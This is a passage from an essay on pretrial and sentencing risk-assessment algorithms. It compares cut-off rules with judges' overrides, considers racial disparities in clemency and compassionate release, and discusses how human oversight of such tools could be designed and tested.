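| Detain at 4 or more, judges may override | 120 | 20 | Yes, at scores of 4 and 5 |
| Detain at 5 or more, no overrides | 120 | 18 | No |
| Detain at 6, no overrides | 160 | 32 | No |

Moving the cut-off from 4 to 5 releases as many young people as the two judges did, with two fewer cases of misconduct. There is less misconduct because the new cut-off releases all 40 defendants with a score of 4, while Hale's overrides released half of those and half of the riskier group with a score of 5. Release also no longer depends on which judge hears the case. If the county wants to extend Hale's leniency to everyone, it can move the cut-off to 6. That releases 40 more people than the judges did and adds 12 cases of misconduct, a trade-off the county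 can debate before it adopts the rule.

If the county instead removed age from the formula, the scores would understate the risk from young defendants and overstate it for older ones. It is clearer to keep the best available prediction and decide openly to accept more risk from young defendants.

The rule does harm some defendants. With the cut-off at 5, the 20 defendants with that score whom Hale would have released stay in jail, though 13 of them would have caused no trouble. The rule makes no allowance for someone who turned 23 the day before the hearing, or for a 45-year-old who scores 4 because he missed two court dates while in custody elsewhere. The county can write an exception once it learns about him, but that will be too late for him, and the next unusual case will be different. Letting judges make exceptions for unusual cases will help some of these people but bring back some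 of the difference between Hale and Ives.

The justification for an age rule also depends on whether it applies to bail or sentencing. At sentencing, lawmakers can argue that young offenders are less to blame. In Virginia, they could raise the cut-off for recommending an alternative to jail, which would help offset the harm that strictly following the algorithm would have done to young defendants. At bail, nobody has yet established blame, so lawmakers would need to argue that detention is particularly harmful to young people, or that it is reasonable to accept a somewhat higher risk from them.

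Broad categories can also reduce racial bias in leniency. *When Mercy Discriminates* cites President Obama's clemency programme, which concentrated on people who had served at least ten years and would get shorter sentences under current law. Black people made up 70.9 per cent of those who received clemency. Under President George W. Bush, all but 13 of the 189 people pardoned were white. But Obama's figure mainly reflects who was eligible, so it doesn't show that officials treated similar applicants alike. Many eligible people were serving sentences for crack cocaine offences, and most people convicted of those offences were Black.

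Federal compassionate release provides a better comparison because its success rate is known. Prisoners can ask a judge for early release on grounds such as illness, old age or the need to care for a child. Approval rates varied by only 2.2 per cent between racial groups. But in fiscal year 2020, judges in one region, the First Circuit, granted 47.5 per cent of requests, while those in the Fifth Circuit granted only 13.7 per cent. The written grounds for release may have helped to keep the racial gap small, but they did not prevent a large difference between courts. Compassionate release applies after sentencing, so it is at best indirect evidence about bail.

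### Changing how judges override

Judges who keep some power to override an algorithm may not use it to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in a survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, finds that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Such policies make a faulty tool look safe, while agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm it does. In *Loomis*, the court likewise relied on judges to notice what COMPAS misses. Dane County's trial supports Green's doubts, since seeing the scores didn't make commissioners noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject. But the better judges in the mid-Atlantic city and the Pennsylvania child welfare workers are reasons not to abandon human oversight entirely.

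Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review both the justification and the evidence through a democratic process. For a bail tool, this would mean testing the override rules as well as the scores. The Dane County and Utah trials randomized whether judges saw a score, but not what they had to do to reject it, so the evidence for particular changes to override rules is mostly indirect.

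Courts have more experience with requiring written reasons than with any other proposal. Kentucky's bail judges had to give only a token reason for rejecting leniency, and most of them kept rejecting it. A stricter requirement might do more. Most of the Virginia judges surveyed predicted that one would increase the use of alternatives to jail at sentencing, but the survey did not test this. The burden would be greater at bail, where writing an explanation could take longer than the hearing.

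Written reasons would be useful even if they changed no decisions. If Judge Brooks recorded that he released people because they had sick parents at home, researchers could compare those defendants with one another and stop mistaking his sympathy for noise. If many judges gave the same reason, a committee could consider adding it to the rule for everyone. Some judges would write down respectable reasons that weren't the real ones, so someone would need to check the reasons against patterns in their decisions.

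Less evidence supports giving judges feedback on outcomes. It made no visible difference in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' small experiment with lay people. At bail, feedback could even make judges harsher, because they can learn that someone they released committed a crime but never that someone they jailed would have been harmless. A single violent case made judges in the mid-Atlantic city harsher for several shifts. It would be safer to give judges regular totals, including how many of the people they released came back to court without a new arrest.

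Courts could also make lenient overrides easier than harsh ones. Kentucky's 2011 law partly did this for bail, because a judge needed a reason to demand money but not to waive it. Judges became more lenient, though the law changed other things too. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. The argument for this approach is that a harsh override jails, or demands money from, someone whose risk the county has already decided to accept. But judges sometimes know about real dangers that the tool misses, such as a recent threat to a witness. A court could allow for these cases by requiring a prompt hearing, with a lawyer and specific evidence, before any harsh override.

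Sentencing differs from bail because a harsh override may reflect how serious the crime was, not just a guess about the future. In Virginia, judges must justify sparing jail for defendants above the tool's cut-off.

Finally, a court could give more latitude to bail judges with good records. None of the studies describes a court that has tried this. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' past accuracy partly predicted their later accuracy, but not precisely enough to grade individual judges. A ranking based on defendants' misconduct would also penalize judges like Brooks, who knowingly accept more risk from people they want to spare. And defendants' chances of an exception would still depend on which judge they were assigned, because only some judges would have permission to make one.
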